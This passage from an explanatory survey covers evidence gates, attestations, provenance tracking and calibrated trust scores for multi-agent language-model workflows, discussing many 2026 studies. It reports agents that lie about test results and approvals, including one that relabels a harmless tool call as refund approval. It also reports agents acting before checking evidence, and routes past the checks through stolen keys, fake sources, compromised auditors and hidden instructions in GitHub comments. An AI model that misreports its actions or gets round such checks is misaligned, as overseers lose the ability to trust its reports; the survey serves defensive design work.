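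Khosravi and Huo calculated that a perfect filter that rejected unsupported answers afterwards and let the agent rephrase them without limit would score 43.5. That is better than the gate alone but far below the gate with completion, because rephrasing an answer adds no evidence. This supports early checking better than the financial experiment did, since the late check here could at least repair the answer. In a second comparison, the weaker conclusions were removed, so the agent had to prove the strongest one or say nothing, and the score fell to 8.1. When evidence is partial, a gate therefore does better to forward a weaker claim than to hold everything.

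### Fixed code decides what goes on the record

PRIME's agent chooses from a prewritten list of conclusions. *Agentic Interpretation* lets the model write its own claims, but fixed code in the harness decides whether to admit them. The model proposes a record, such as an analysis of one test with the file and line that support it. The harness checks the proposal, grades it and adds it to a permanent file. The model can't remove an entry from this file, even an inconvenient one.

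Each slot has one of four grades. It is *open* when empty, *filled* when it contains only prose, *cited* when it refers to a line that exists, and *witnessed* when the harness has run something and observed the result. If the model writes that it reproduced a crash, the entry gets at most *cited*. The harness also refuses a final answer that conflicts with the file, such as "this change is good" after the model has recorded a failing test.

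*Cited* is a very weak grade. In the Boeing workflow, the researcher agent's $71.2 billion figure would get this grade if it pointed to any real line of the filing, even one that didn't support it.

On the 128 code changes, GLM-5 caught about 28 of the 64 bad ones with the system, up from about 10 without it (again calculated from the reported scores). It also wrongly rejected about 12 good changes, up from four. On a harder set of 200, its accuracy rose from 48.5% to 50.7%, while guessing would get 50%. With Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, the differences on the first set were so small that He and colleagues claim no effect. They ran each comparison agent only once, so smaller differences elsewhere may also be noise.

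Some of the benefit comes from better note-taking rather than gating. He and colleagues kept an older answer template with no gate and added only the permanent file and reminders of unfinished work. On a task where the agent had to find the lines responsible for a bug, these additions produced most of the gain. They raised a measure of how high the right lines ranked from 0.240 to 0.600, and the new template and gate raised it to 0.665. For judging code changes, the new template and gate mattered more. A designer who sees an improvement after adding a gate should check whether better note-taking explains it.

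In *GAMMA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a gate in a simulated robot that has to remember past events, such as which container hides a cube. One model turns camera images into short text claims. A second model chooses the robot's next instruction from those claims without seeing the images, so it can't notice when a claim is wrong.

Fixed code compares each claim with an object detector's output and gives one of four verdicts. The last column shows the average success rate over 16 tasks when Liu and colleagues switched that verdict off. The rate was 66.0% with all four verdicts on and 51.2% with no gate.

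| Verdict | Example | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | The button disappears under the gripper, so the claim "pressed the button" enters the memory | Not tested |
| Defer | The button is still visible, so the claim waits and the robot tries again | 62.7% |
| Correct | The claim gives an object's old position, so the code substitutes the nearest matching one | 65.0% |
| Reject | The claim repeats an earlier one, or concerns something that a separate program reports | 55.1% |

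The writer tended to report a button press when one usually happens. Deferral worked as intended, raising the success rate on one button task from 56.7% to 84.4%. However, a claim whose evidence never appears blocks progress until the episode fails.

Rejection made the largest difference, but nearly all of the loss came from three tasks in which a purpose-built program replaces the writer's claim, so little of the difference came from comparing claims with evidence. In two of these tasks, the robot has to copy movements it has seen, and the writer guessed their direction no better than chance even after special training. The replacement programs rely on quirks of the benchmark, such as every stroke lasting exactly 50 video frames. One program read all 33 strokes correctly during development but got 66 of 79 fully right in the evaluation.

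Liu and colleagues' gate helped a small model and one about ten times its size almost equally on the 13 tasks where both models had the same replacement programs. The small model gained 17.8 points on these tasks, and the task-by-task results give a gain of 17.2 for the larger one. Liu and colleagues argue that the gate helps weaker models more, because it added 25.1 points for the small model and 14.8 for the larger one, but those figures include three tasks where the replacement programs differed between the models.

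### Do agents gather the evidence before they act?

These gates would add little if agents reliably checked the facts before acting. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested whether agents do this using SafeActBench, a set of 656 simulated cases in areas such as customer service, healthcare and finance. In a typical case, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge. Before paying, it should find out which charge the customer means, whether that charge is a duplicate and whether it qualifies for a refund.

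Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with two harnesses each. In cases that called for a single action, agents acted before completing the required evidence in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they acted. When agents completed the evidence first, nine of the ten model-harness combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time. This suggests a gate could help at the investigation stage, which was the weak point.

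The agents never saw the list of required evidence, so some of these early actions may reflect a different view of how much checking is enough. That explanation is less convincing for a second experiment, in which Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in 43 cases. Three combinations still acted in 46.5–53.5% of the runs they completed. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent called the tool that should have returned the missing record, but this doesn't establish that it saw the record was missing before it acted.

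Oddly, agents acted less often when the requester said that somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. They then acted in only 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases. A reminder that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect.

SafeActBench scores these runs with fixed code that keeps its own ledger. Each entry links a fact to the interaction that produced it and to the entity and state it describes. The fact counts as evidence only for that entity and state, so reading that charge C1 was $49.99 doesn't establish the amount of charge C2, even if C2 was also $49.99. Lin and colleagues tested this rule by replacing valid evidence in recorded runs. The evaluator rejected all 20 runs with evidence about the wrong entity and all 30 with evidence about an outdated state. A gate with the same rule would catch the researcher agent copying last year's cost from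 the neighbouring column, an error that a plain number matcher accepts.

At first, this strictness led the evaluator to wrongly reject four runs that had established the facts in another valid way. Lin and colleagues traced all four errors to a fault in how it handled dates. After they fixed this, reviewers from the team examined 300 of its decisions. They disagreed with three of the 150 in which it found an action supported and two of the 150 in which it didn't. That is a good record, but the evaluator had a hand-written list of requirements for each case. For a gate in an ordinary workflow, a person or a model would have to write those lists.

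### When the source or the rules are wrong

The main objection to all these designs is that a claim can meet every requirement and still be false. Khosravi and Huo accept this, and warn that "authorization is not truth". Their reply is that the gate narrows down where an error can come from. If the software enforces the routes and reports the result faithfully, then:

P(user sees an unjustified conclusion) ≤ P(the rules are wrong) + P(a recorded check result is wrong)

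Somebody can test the two parts separately, by comparing the rules with what the organization intended and the recorded results with the documents.

Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME with rules that a language model had written from the US regulation on reporting clinical trial results. PRIME's fixed code applied the rules to 1,999 trial registrations, and the researchers compared its conclusions with those of an independent tracker. Seventy conclusions, or 3.5%, were stronger than the tracker's. Of these, 55 involved trials that had filed for a deadline extension, which the generated rules did not cover. A designer who knows that one missing rule caused most of the errors can add it.

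In the same test, on 600 of the registrations, the agent with no gate made no unsupported claims, while PRIME with automatic completion made them in 3.2% of cases. The agent alone stopped at cautious conclusions, such as that a trial must report its results at some point. PRIME went on to the strongest conclusion that the faulty rules allowed. It scored much higher, 47.7 against 31.2, but a gate that also pushes the agent toward stronger claims will spread any mistake in its rules.

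Lin and colleagues offer a practical way to look for missing or unnecessary requirements by comparing the official ones with lists written by people who haven't seen them. For each of 120 cases, two people wrote down what they thought an agent should establish before acting. They agreed on whether a requirement was necessary 93.4% of the time. However, everyone who wrote a list belonged to the research team and might share its blind spots.

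None of these checks catches an error in the source itself. PRIME's main benchmark treats the public records as correct by definition, and the tracker in the clinical trial test reads the same registry as PRIME, so an error in a record would not show up in either result. He and colleagues similarly limit their guarantee to what the harness checked, which does not include whether the model interpreted the code correctly. For Boeing's costs, a designer can write a route that requires the filing and rejects a data vendor's page. But if Boeing's accountants made a mistake in the filing, the gate would pass the wrong figure until the company corrected its accounts.

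## What does an attestation add to a claim?

An attestation records who made a claim, which source they used and how they got from the source to the claim. It often lets a gate repeat the check too, but it doesn't guarantee that the claim is true. Cao and Dou found that claims changed far less between agents when their provenance was passed along with them, but part of that effect may come from agents just copying a field.

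### Four types of claim

Kadaboina proposes an attestation format called Pramāṇa, which takes its name and its four types from classical Indian epistemology, where a *pramāṇa* is a means of valid knowledge. All attestations share some fields, such as the attester and the time, and each type also has its own fields and its own check.

| Type | Extra fields | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Value, unit, method, source address, uncertainty | Fetch the source record and compare the value | Boeing's costs were $71.2 billion |
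| Inference | Premises and the rule applied to them | Apply the rule to the premises again | Costs rose 8.3% |
| Analogy | A reference case and, optionally, a similarity score | Recalculate the similarity | The rise resembles one at another manufacturer |
| Citation | Source address, exact excerpt, time of retrieval | Fetch the source and look for the excerpt | The filing mentions supply chain disruptions |

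For the wrong cost figure, the researcher agent's attestation could look like this, with simplified field names and an invented identifier and time:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | cost-001 |
| Type | Measurement |
| Claim | Boeing's cost of goods sold in the fiscal year of this filing was $71.2 billion |
| Attester | Researcher agent |
| Time | 5 March 2026, 09:14 UTC |
| Value and unit | 71.2 billion US dollars |
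| Method | Read from the cost line of the income statement |
| Source | Address of the filing and location of the cost line |
| Uncertainty | ±0.05 billion, from rounding |
| Source digest | Hash of the filing as the agent retrieved it |
| Signature | Made with the researcher agent's key |

A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. The verifier fetches the filing, confirms that the hash matches and compares the cost line with the attested value. It finds $63.1 billion and returns "rejected". Nothing about the attestation looks wrong until that comparison. The attestation helps by specifying which line the verifier should read and which unit to expect.

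The analyst agent's growth rate would pass its own check because the arithmetic is right, so a gate also has to look up whether its premises, the two years' costs, passed theirs. Pramāṇa's first version covers the claims of a single agent, and Kadaboina leaves inferences built on other agents' measurements to a later version. Until then, designers of workflows like the Boeing one would have to build that lookup themselves.

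Citations have the opposite problem, because the check can reject a good one. A verifier must reject a citation if the page's hash no longer matches the recorded one. If a news site corrects a typo elsewhere on the page, the citation fails even though the quoted sentence is still there. A gate should treat a hash mismatch as a reason to look again rather than as evidence against the claim.

If the attestation for an analogy leaves out the similarity score, the check returns "verified" as long as the similarity calculation runs, even if the two cases have little in common. Kadaboina advises regulated organisations to require the score.

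Measurement and citation checks give the same result every time, as long as the source doesn't change. An inference check is repeatable only if a fixed procedure applies the rule. If a hosted language model applies it, a second run can give a different verdict even with identical settings. An auditor can then see the model's input and output but can't count on reproducing the verdict. The supply chain explanation would have this weaker kind of record.

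Kadaboina has not tested whether Pramāṇa makes a workflow's output more accurate. A formal check of 38,563 possible states found no violation of the format's own rules, such as the rule that a user never sees a claim without a logged verification, which is evidence that the rules are consistent. The paper's experiment tested the main alternative, having language models review each other's work. When three models voted on short programs, they flagged 98 of 100 faulty ones but also 27 of 100 reference solutions. Some of those reference solutions had real defects that the tests had missed, so the actual false-alarm rate is below 27%.

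### What signatures, hashes and anchors establish

To protect a record, software first puts it into a standard layout, so that the same content always gives the same hash. It then calculates the hash, and the attester signs the record with a secret key. The software can also anchor the record by publishing the hash through an outside service, such as a timestamping service or a public log. Anyone who receives the record can recalculate the hash and compare it with the original.

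Brömme sets out what each mechanism supports, what it relies on and what it leaves open.

| Mechanism | What it supports | What it relies on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The record has not changed since somebody hashed it | The record is still available in the standard layout | Whether the record is true or complete |
| Signature | A particular key signed the record | The key belongs to the named party and nobody has stolen it | Whether the signer was honest or right |
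| Anchor | The hash existed by a certain time | The outside service is available and independently verifiable | When the event itself happened |

If the researcher agent signed, hashed and anchored its $71.2 billion figure, a gate could establish that the error came from that agent and that nobody altered the figure afterwards, which is useful for repairs. For a copied figure, signed records at each handoff would show where it first appeared, without relying on a model's guess.

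A record can also be authentic and intact but easy to misread. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, therefore treat agreement on fields and units as a separate property. If the attestation gives the cost as 63,100 and labels the unit "thousands" instead of "millions", the signature and hash will still verify even though the figure is too small by a factor of 1,000. They also distinguish whether a record is acceptable under someone's policy from whether it is sufficient for a particular decision. A signed vendor record might be enough for a first draft but not for a published analysis.

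The same limits apply to signatures on whole model outputs. *AEX* (2026) proposes a signed record that links a hosted language model's complete answer to the request it received. A gate could use this record to detect changes made to the analyst agent's text after the model produced it. The record would not show that the text is true, or that the provider ran a particular version of the model.

### A recorded human approval

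Brömme's main example is record ae-0042, in which a human analyst approves a software agent's action under version 1.3 of a company policy. The record names the analyst and the agent and gives the time as 15:55 UTC on 6 September 2026. It links to the discussion that preceded the decision and contains the hash of the previous record, so that a missing record can be detected. The analyst and two components of the evidence system sign it.

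Brömme argues that this record shows only that the stored approval matches the version somebody anchored, and that this version existed by the time of the anchor. It doesn't establish that the analyst had the authority to approve the action, understood the consequences or made a wise choice. To check authority, a gate would need a separate record of the analyst's role and its limits at that time. The anchored record also can't rule out conversations that nobody logged.

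Suppose the agent acted at 15:57 and the approval record was anchored at 16:00. The anchor shows that the record existed by 16:00, but not that the approval came before the action. The 15:55 approval time is weaker evidence because it comes from the organisation's own clock. If the order matters, the gate should wait for the anchor before letting the agent act, or get evidence of the order from a party that the agent can't influence.

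It can also be unclear what the person approved. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an agent that names one of its own tool calls "refund-81-approved". A person approves the call, which only reads a file, and the agent then presents the approval as permission for a refund. Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, blocks this by linking the approval to the request and the actual call, then checking that the approval covers the claim.

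Some approvals may have no record at all. For this, Brömme suggests a coverage rate:

C = M / N

N is the number of events that should have a record, and M is the number of those that have a valid one. If 20 payments needed approval and the log holds 18 approvals, C is 0.9. N has to come from a source other than the log, such as the bank's list of payments. If that source also omits the two payments with no recorded approval, C becomes 18/18 and no longer shows the gap.

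### Does provenance survive rewriting?

These records help a later agent only if they are still attached when it receives the claim. Cao and Dou tested this with claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, using only claims labeled as having too little evidence to support or refute them. Each claim went through five stages. At each stage, a language model had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next stage, although it had no new evidence and no way to verify anything.

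In the text-only condition, each model received and returned plain text. In the provenance condition, it received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and returned all of this as structured data. Cao and Dou used five small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each model alone through all five stages, then ran the five models in the fixed order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite. Another model tested whether each output and the original claim entailed each other.

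| Result after stage five | Same model, text only | Same model, provenance | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Unsupported additions, as a share of the statements | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

The framework greatly improves how faithfully agents pass a claim on, but it does not verify or block claims. A false claim that starts with too little evidence therefore reaches stage five intact and still lacking evidence. This may well be better for a gate, since the claim is still recognisable and is labelled as unsupported. But Cao and Dou did not test whether a later agent would act on the label, for example by leaving the claim out of a report.

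Change isn't always harmful either. If an agent in the text-only condition knew a claim was false and wrote the opposite, the comparison would count that as a contradiction. Cao and Dou acknowledge that an output can contradict an unsupported claim without being false. Some of the 20.67% may therefore be corrections, though probably not most, given how much unsupported detail the same models added.

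Copying probably explains part of the gain. In the mixed sequence with provenance, every output of the first three models was equivalent to the original, and the average distance in meaning was 0.000, so these outputs likely repeat the claim nearly word for word. The structured format has a field for the claim text, and the easiest way to fill it is to paste in the text from the prompt. In the text-only condition, the models are asked for a summary, and the natural response is to rewrite the claim.

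A third condition could separate the two effects by having agents receive and return the same structured data, with the claim text but without its support status, source or evidence. If the claims stayed just as stable, the stability would be due to the format. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of their framework separately and suggest doing so in future work.

Copying may work well for a gate. A program could copy the claim and its record to the next step without letting the agent change them, which would be cheaper and more reliable than asking a language model. The difficulty comes when an agent has to transform the claim, as the analyst agent does when it turns two costs into a growth rate. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence, describes it as an open problem to keep provenance reliable for single claims through long runs of paraphrase, summary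 and reuse. Cao and Dou's task doesn't test this, because the ideal output at every stage is the original claim.

The models also preserved provenance less reliably than the claim's meaning. At stage four of the mixed sequence, Mistral kept the meaning in 95.80% of outputs but returned complete provenance in only 64.60%. Granite's provenance score at stage five was 99.93%, but the measure compares each output only with what that agent received. At most 64.60% of the runs can have kept complete provenance at every stage, so a designer who checked only the last stage would miss most of the losses.

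### Who checks the attester?

In the Boeing attestation above, the researcher agent vouches for its own claim. Ghosh points out that a lying agent "signs its own lie". Proof-Carrying Messages therefore relies on records that the agent doesn't write. The agent's tool calls go through a separate service, which holds the keys and keeps a log that the agent can't edit. For important calls, a trusted program runs the tool and reports the result. A claim such as "the tests passed" counts as proven only if one of these outside records supports it.

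Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which contained lies about things like test results and approvals. The receiver rejected 626 of the lies and accepted 76 with a warning that they were unproven. It fully accepted the other ten, which all cited outdated evidence. In these cases, the tests had passed, somebody changed the code, the tests then failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. Agent2Agent, a widely used protocol for messages between agents, let all 712 through, but it isn't designed to check the claims in messages. Ghosh wrote both the protocol and the benchmark, so the lies may be the kinds that the protocol handles best.

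The result also applies only to claims about recorded events, such as fetching a filing. No outside record covers how the agent then interprets the filing. Everyone still has to trust the separate service, because the receiver will accept any false records it writes.

Stolen keys are another danger. In some designs, only the agent receiving a task signs the record of who assigned it. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, show that a thief with that agent's key can pretend a trusted agent delegated the work. Their system requires both agents to sign. In a small test, all 30 genuine tasks passed, and the system rejected a claim signed only with the receiving agent's key. Tasks took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without the evidence.

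One objection to all these designs is that they move the trust problem to whoever signs or keeps the log. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, answers this objection for attestations that an agent is good at some task, such as summarising contracts, by proposing that the attester act as a notary whose work others can repeat. The attester publishes the test, the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) and a signed transcript, rather than certifying that the agent is reliable. Anyone who doubts the result can run the test again. A caller who trusts no attester can still test the agent directly, though this takes more resources.

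This reply works well for the cost figure. The attester would state that it compared a specific value with a specific line of a file, and a gate could repeat the comparison in moments. The gate doesn't have to repeat every check. If it repeats a random 10% and an attester has falsified 20 results, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the attester has falsified only one, the chance is 10%. Spot checks will therefore usually catch an attester that falsifies many results but will probably miss a single well-chosen falsification, so a gate should always repeat the checks on which the most depends.

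Repeating a check doesn't help if the source is fake. An attacker can put up a page that lists $71.2 billion and attest to it, and everyone who repeats the check will find a match. Kadaboina says that Pramāṇa makes such an attack observable but does not prevent it. The gate needs its own rule about which sources count. It could, for example, require the regulator's copy of the filing.

Mittal also concedes that some work takes too much effort to repeat, so trust in it again rests on the attester's authority. The explanation for Boeing's costs is an example, since an analyst could spend days on it and reach a different view. Brömme finds the same problem in audits of agent systems. If the auditor is an agent that shares its keys and storage with the system it audits, an attacker who controls that system can also produce a clean report with a valid signature. Brömme recommends separate keys,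 a separate route for collecting records and occasional checks by people, but leaves open whether more evidence about the auditor would solve the problem or only move it to another level.

### Trust by standing

When nobody can repeat a check, a system can instead judge a claim by how trusted its source is. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a deployed system that does this. AI agents that work on GitHub projects read comments and bug reports from strangers, some containing spam or hidden instructions meant to take control of the agent. The filter removes content below a chosen trust level before the agent sees it.

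| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that have become part of the project's main code |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private projects |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users on the project's block list |

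A maintainer (someone who runs the project) sets the minimum level. GitHub Next suggests "merged" for an agent that reviews code and "unapproved" for one that sorts bug reports, because the second agent has to read what the community writes. Maintainers can also raise a single comment to "approved" with a label or, if they turn the option on, a thumbs-up. A thumbs-down overrides a thumbs-up, and a block overrides everything.

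The filter has two parts. One part knows how GitHub works and attaches integrity tags to each item. The other compares sets of tags without knowing what they mean:

the agent may read an item ⇔ the agent's required tags ⊆ the item's tags

This division makes the system easy to extend, since a new source of content needs only a new program to attach the tags. It also means the comparison ignores the item's content. At the "approved" setting, the agent would see a maintainer's wrong diagnosis of a bug but not a newcomer's correct one. That limitation is reasonable in a filter meant to keep out hostile instructions, but the comparison would be a poor final test of factual claims. A gate could still use the author's standing as one input to a trust score.

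GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, because the attacker's comments will still count as approved. Ordinary use can cause a milder version of this problem, because a thumbs-up applies to a whole comment. If a maintainer gives a thumbs-up for the fix proposed in the last line, the agent also receives a wrong explanation in the first line as approved content.

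## How is a trust score computed and calibrated?

A gate can compute a trust score by adding up the results of several checks, by fitting a statistical model to labelled examples, or by scoring each aspect of a claim separately. The score is often not a probability, and a claim can score above 0.9 even when its source doesn't support it. A gate can still use such a score if people label a sample of claims and the designer uses that sample to choose the threshold. The error rate estimated from that sample holds only while new claims resemble the labelled ones.

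### A weighted sum

*LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the Bangladesh Labour Act of 2006. One agent argues for the worker and another for the employer. They can cite only passages that other agents have already retrieved, and each claim has to name its passages and quote them exactly. Every claim gets this score:

trust = 0.35 × validity + 0.25 × fidelity + 0.20 × provenance + 0.20 × confidence

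- *Validity* is the share of cited passages that are among the retrieved ones.
- *Fidelity* is the share of quotations that appear word for word in the cited passage.
- *Provenance* is an average rating of how the system came by the validly cited passages.
- *Confidence* is the number that the arguing agent gives its own claim.

Suppose an agent cites two retrieved passages but misquotes one of them. Validity is 1 and fidelity is 0.5. With provenance at 0.8 and confidence at 0.9, the score is:

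0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.815

A claim with no evidence scores 0, however confident the agent is. Otherwise, a strong input can make up for a weak one. Raising the agent's confidence from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.1 to the score, as much as correcting 40% of its quotations.

LabourCrew limits this with a Citation Checker, which runs after the threshold and doesn't use a language model. It removes any accepted claim with a missing passage or an inexact quotation, so it would remove the 0.815 claim even if the score passed. Every claim that gets through the checker has a validity and fidelity of 1, so its score was 0.6 + 0.20 × provenance + 0.20 × confidence. Among these claims, only the way the system retrieved the passages and the agent's stated confidence affect whether a claim passes the threshold.

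Now suppose a section of the law gives permanent workers 120 days' notice. The worker's agent claims that temporary workers also get 120 days, and quotes the section exactly. Validity and fidelity are both 1, and the other inputs are the same as before:

0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.94

The section doesn't support this claim, but the claim still scores higher than the misquoted one. None of the four inputs compares the claim's meaning with the passage's.

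A language model audit is meant to catch this by looking for missing passages and for contradictions between the two sides. It might detect that nobody has retrieved the section on temporary workers. However, the audit's verdict determines whether a claim is admitted in LabourCrew's "categorical" mode only. In the "calibrated" mode, which Faria and colleagues favour, the score determines this. The audit can still trigger a search for more evidence, but it can't block the claim. The Citation Checker won't block it either, because the quotation is exact.

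Faria and colleagues acknowledge that a well-cited claim can be wrong. Their 99.1% citation precision is the share of accepted citations that pass the gate's checks on passages and quotations, so a wrong claim can still count as a success, as the notice claim would. A designer could fix this by requiring a separate entailment check that accurate quoting could not replace.

### Fitted weights and separate scores

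Faria and colleagues fixed their weights in advance, while Mohsenzadegan and colleagues fitted the weights of VeriWeave Govern to synthetic examples. The score for a piece of evidence *e* is:

*s*(*e*) = σ(**w** · φ(*e*) + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here φ(*e*) is the list of features, such as authority and signature, **w** holds their weights and *b* is a constant. The function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 2 gives 0.88, which passes VeriWeave's threshold of 0.76, and a total of 1 gives 0.73, which doesn't. Strong features can offset weak ones here too, but only within a single document, because VeriWeave applies its rules on required types of evidence afterwards.

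In a test on 60,000 synthetic cases, the full VeriWeave system never allowed an action it should have stopped. Without the evidence gate, it wrongly allowed the action in 28.7% of all cases. The benchmark's correct answers follow the same kind of evidence rules that VeriWeave enforces, so removing the gate was bound to worsen its results.

A smaller test used 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people judged each scenario independently and agreed on all of them. VeriWeave matched their decision in 120 scenarios and sent the other 30 to review, although both people would have allowed the action. The language model Gemma 4 31B matched their decision in 146, but it sent three actions to review that both people and VeriWeave would have blocked. Neither system approved anything unsafe, so on these scenarios the strict rules added many reviews without preventing any unsafe approvals.

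TrustBench, a check that agents run just before they act, keeps separate scores for aspects such as factual consistency, citations and timeliness. Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench*, reason that an agent can judge its facts well and still be overconfident about its citations. TrustBench therefore learns a separate correction for each aspect. Beforehand, the agent answers questions and states its confidence in each answer, and another language model rates the answers. Isotonic regression then fits a curve that maps confidence to rating and never falls as confidence rises. For example, if answers given with 90% confidence receive an average rating of 0.6, the curve converts a later stated confidence of 90% to 0.6.

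Separate scores can help a reviewer see what is wrong, for example that a cited source doesn't exist. But TrustBench also merges its scores to decide whether to proceed, warn or block, so one good result can again hide a bad one. The merged score gives corrected confidence a weight of 0.3 and live checks a weight of 0.7, so a corrected confidence of 0.6 and a check score of 0.9 give 0.81.

Corrected confidence alone reduced harmful actions only slightly, but the full system reduced them to 10–13% of the original number. The test set contained only actions already identified as harmful, so a gate that blocked everything would have reduced them to zero. Sharma and colleagues report that agents still completed most of their tasks but give no figure. The weak result for confidence also casts doubt on LabourCrew's score, because the agent's uncorrected confidence is one of only two inputs that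 vary among claims with perfect citations.

### Measuring calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that about 80% of claims scored 0.8 are correct. Researchers commonly report three measures:

- *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups claims with similar scores and finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct claims in each group. It then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.
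- The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct claim counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better.
- *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, and AUROC is how often the correct one has the higher score. A coin flip would get 0.5.

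Suppose three gates score the same ten claims, six of which are correct.

| Gate | Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 for the six correct claims, 0.80 for the four wrong ones | 0.35 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.60 for every claim | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.80 for five claims (four correct), 0.40 for the other five (two correct) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

For gate A, the ECE is 0.6 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.80| = 0.35.

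Gate B is perfectly calibrated but useless, because its scores don't distinguish one claim from another. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns about such near-constant scores, and *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) gives an example in which two of them have a better ECE than a much more informative score. A designer who reports only ECE could therefore make a gate look better by making it less informative.

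Gate A has the opposite fault. If its scores were accurate probabilities, about three of the four claims scored 0.80 would be correct, but none of them is. Yet a threshold of 0.9 perfectly separates the correct claims from the wrong ones. A good ranking is enough for a gate that only compares scores with a threshold, provided that someone chose the threshold using labelled claims. A gate needs accurate probabilities if it weighs the harm of an error against the effort of a review, or combines the scores of several claims in a chain.

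*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers AUROC less useful for deployment, because a model that inflates all its scores equally keeps the same AUROC. That is a good argument against choosing a threshold of 0.9 just because it sounds safe. It is less convincing when the gate's threshold is set from labelled claims, because the threshold would rise along with the scores.

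VeriWeave's score resembles gate A. On synthetic test data, its AUROC was 0.984, its Brier score 0.123 and its ECE 0.225. ECE measures the average size of the gap between the score and the share of documents that are acceptable, but not its direction. If the gap near the threshold is about average, either about 53% or about 99% of documents scored 0.76 are acceptable. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore use the score only to accept or reject evidence, not as a probability. A correction curve like TrustBench's could probably calibrate the score without changing the ranking much, but fitting it would require labelled evidence from the real workflow.

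Language models' own confidence can be even less accurate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open models on eight question and data-extraction datasets. Average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and the ECE reached 0.61. Models were most overconfident where they were most often wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 20B was consistently overconfident, but the smaller Llama 3 8B was often underconfident. They don't report an ECE or Brier score, so it isn't clear how well their correction worked.

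All these measures also depend on the judge that decides which answers are correct. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), a language model compared each answer with the known right one and agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time. If such a judge finds that 95% of the top-scoring claims are correct, the 5% it marked wrong may be the judge's mistakes. TrustBench's judge is a small Llama model that rates answers without relying on a reference answer, so TrustBench's curves predict that model's ratings rather than whether the answers are correct.

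### Choosing a threshold from labelled claims

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the expected error rate below a target. It doesn't require a calibrated score. LabourCrew applies it as follows:

1. The designer sets a target α, such as 0.10, for the rate at which the gate accepts unfaithful claims (claims that their evidence doesn't support).
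2. The system scores *n* claims, and a person labels each one faithful or unfaithful.
3. For each possible threshold, a program counts the unfaithful claims that the gate would accept. Call this number *k*.
4. The program chooses the lowest threshold for which (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.
5. The gate applies that threshold to new claims. If no threshold qualifies, it rejects every claim.

With 99 labelled claims and a target of 0.10, the counts might look like this:

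| Threshold | Unfaithful claims accepted (*k*) | (*k* + 1) / 100 | Within the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 9 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 14 | 0.15 | No |

The program chooses 0.85. The gate then rejects the misquoted claim at 0.815 and accepts the notice claim at 0.94.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next claim, which the method counts as unfaithful and accepted. If all 100 claims, including the new one, had labels, we could pick the lowest threshold that accepted at most ten unfaithful claims. If the new claim is equally likely to be any of the 100, the chance that it is both unfaithful and accepted would then be at most 10%. In practice the new claim has no label, and counting it as unfaithful and accepted gives a threshold at least as strict. A stricter threshold can't accept more unfaithful claims, so the chance stays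 at or below 10%.

That last step works only if a stricter threshold can never raise the error rate. This holds for the share of *all* claims that are both unfaithful and accepted, but not for the share of *accepted* claims that are unfaithful. For example, if only two claims are accepted and the higher-scoring one is unfaithful, raising the threshold to exclude the faithful one increases the latter share from 50% to 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their basic method can fail badly for error rates that can rise under a stricter threshold.

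A reader of the final answer cares about the share of accepted claims that are unfaithful, which can be much higher than the share of all claims that are both accepted and unfaithful. If a gate accepts half of all claims, and 8% of all claims are both accepted and unfaithful, then 16% of the accepted claims are unfaithful.

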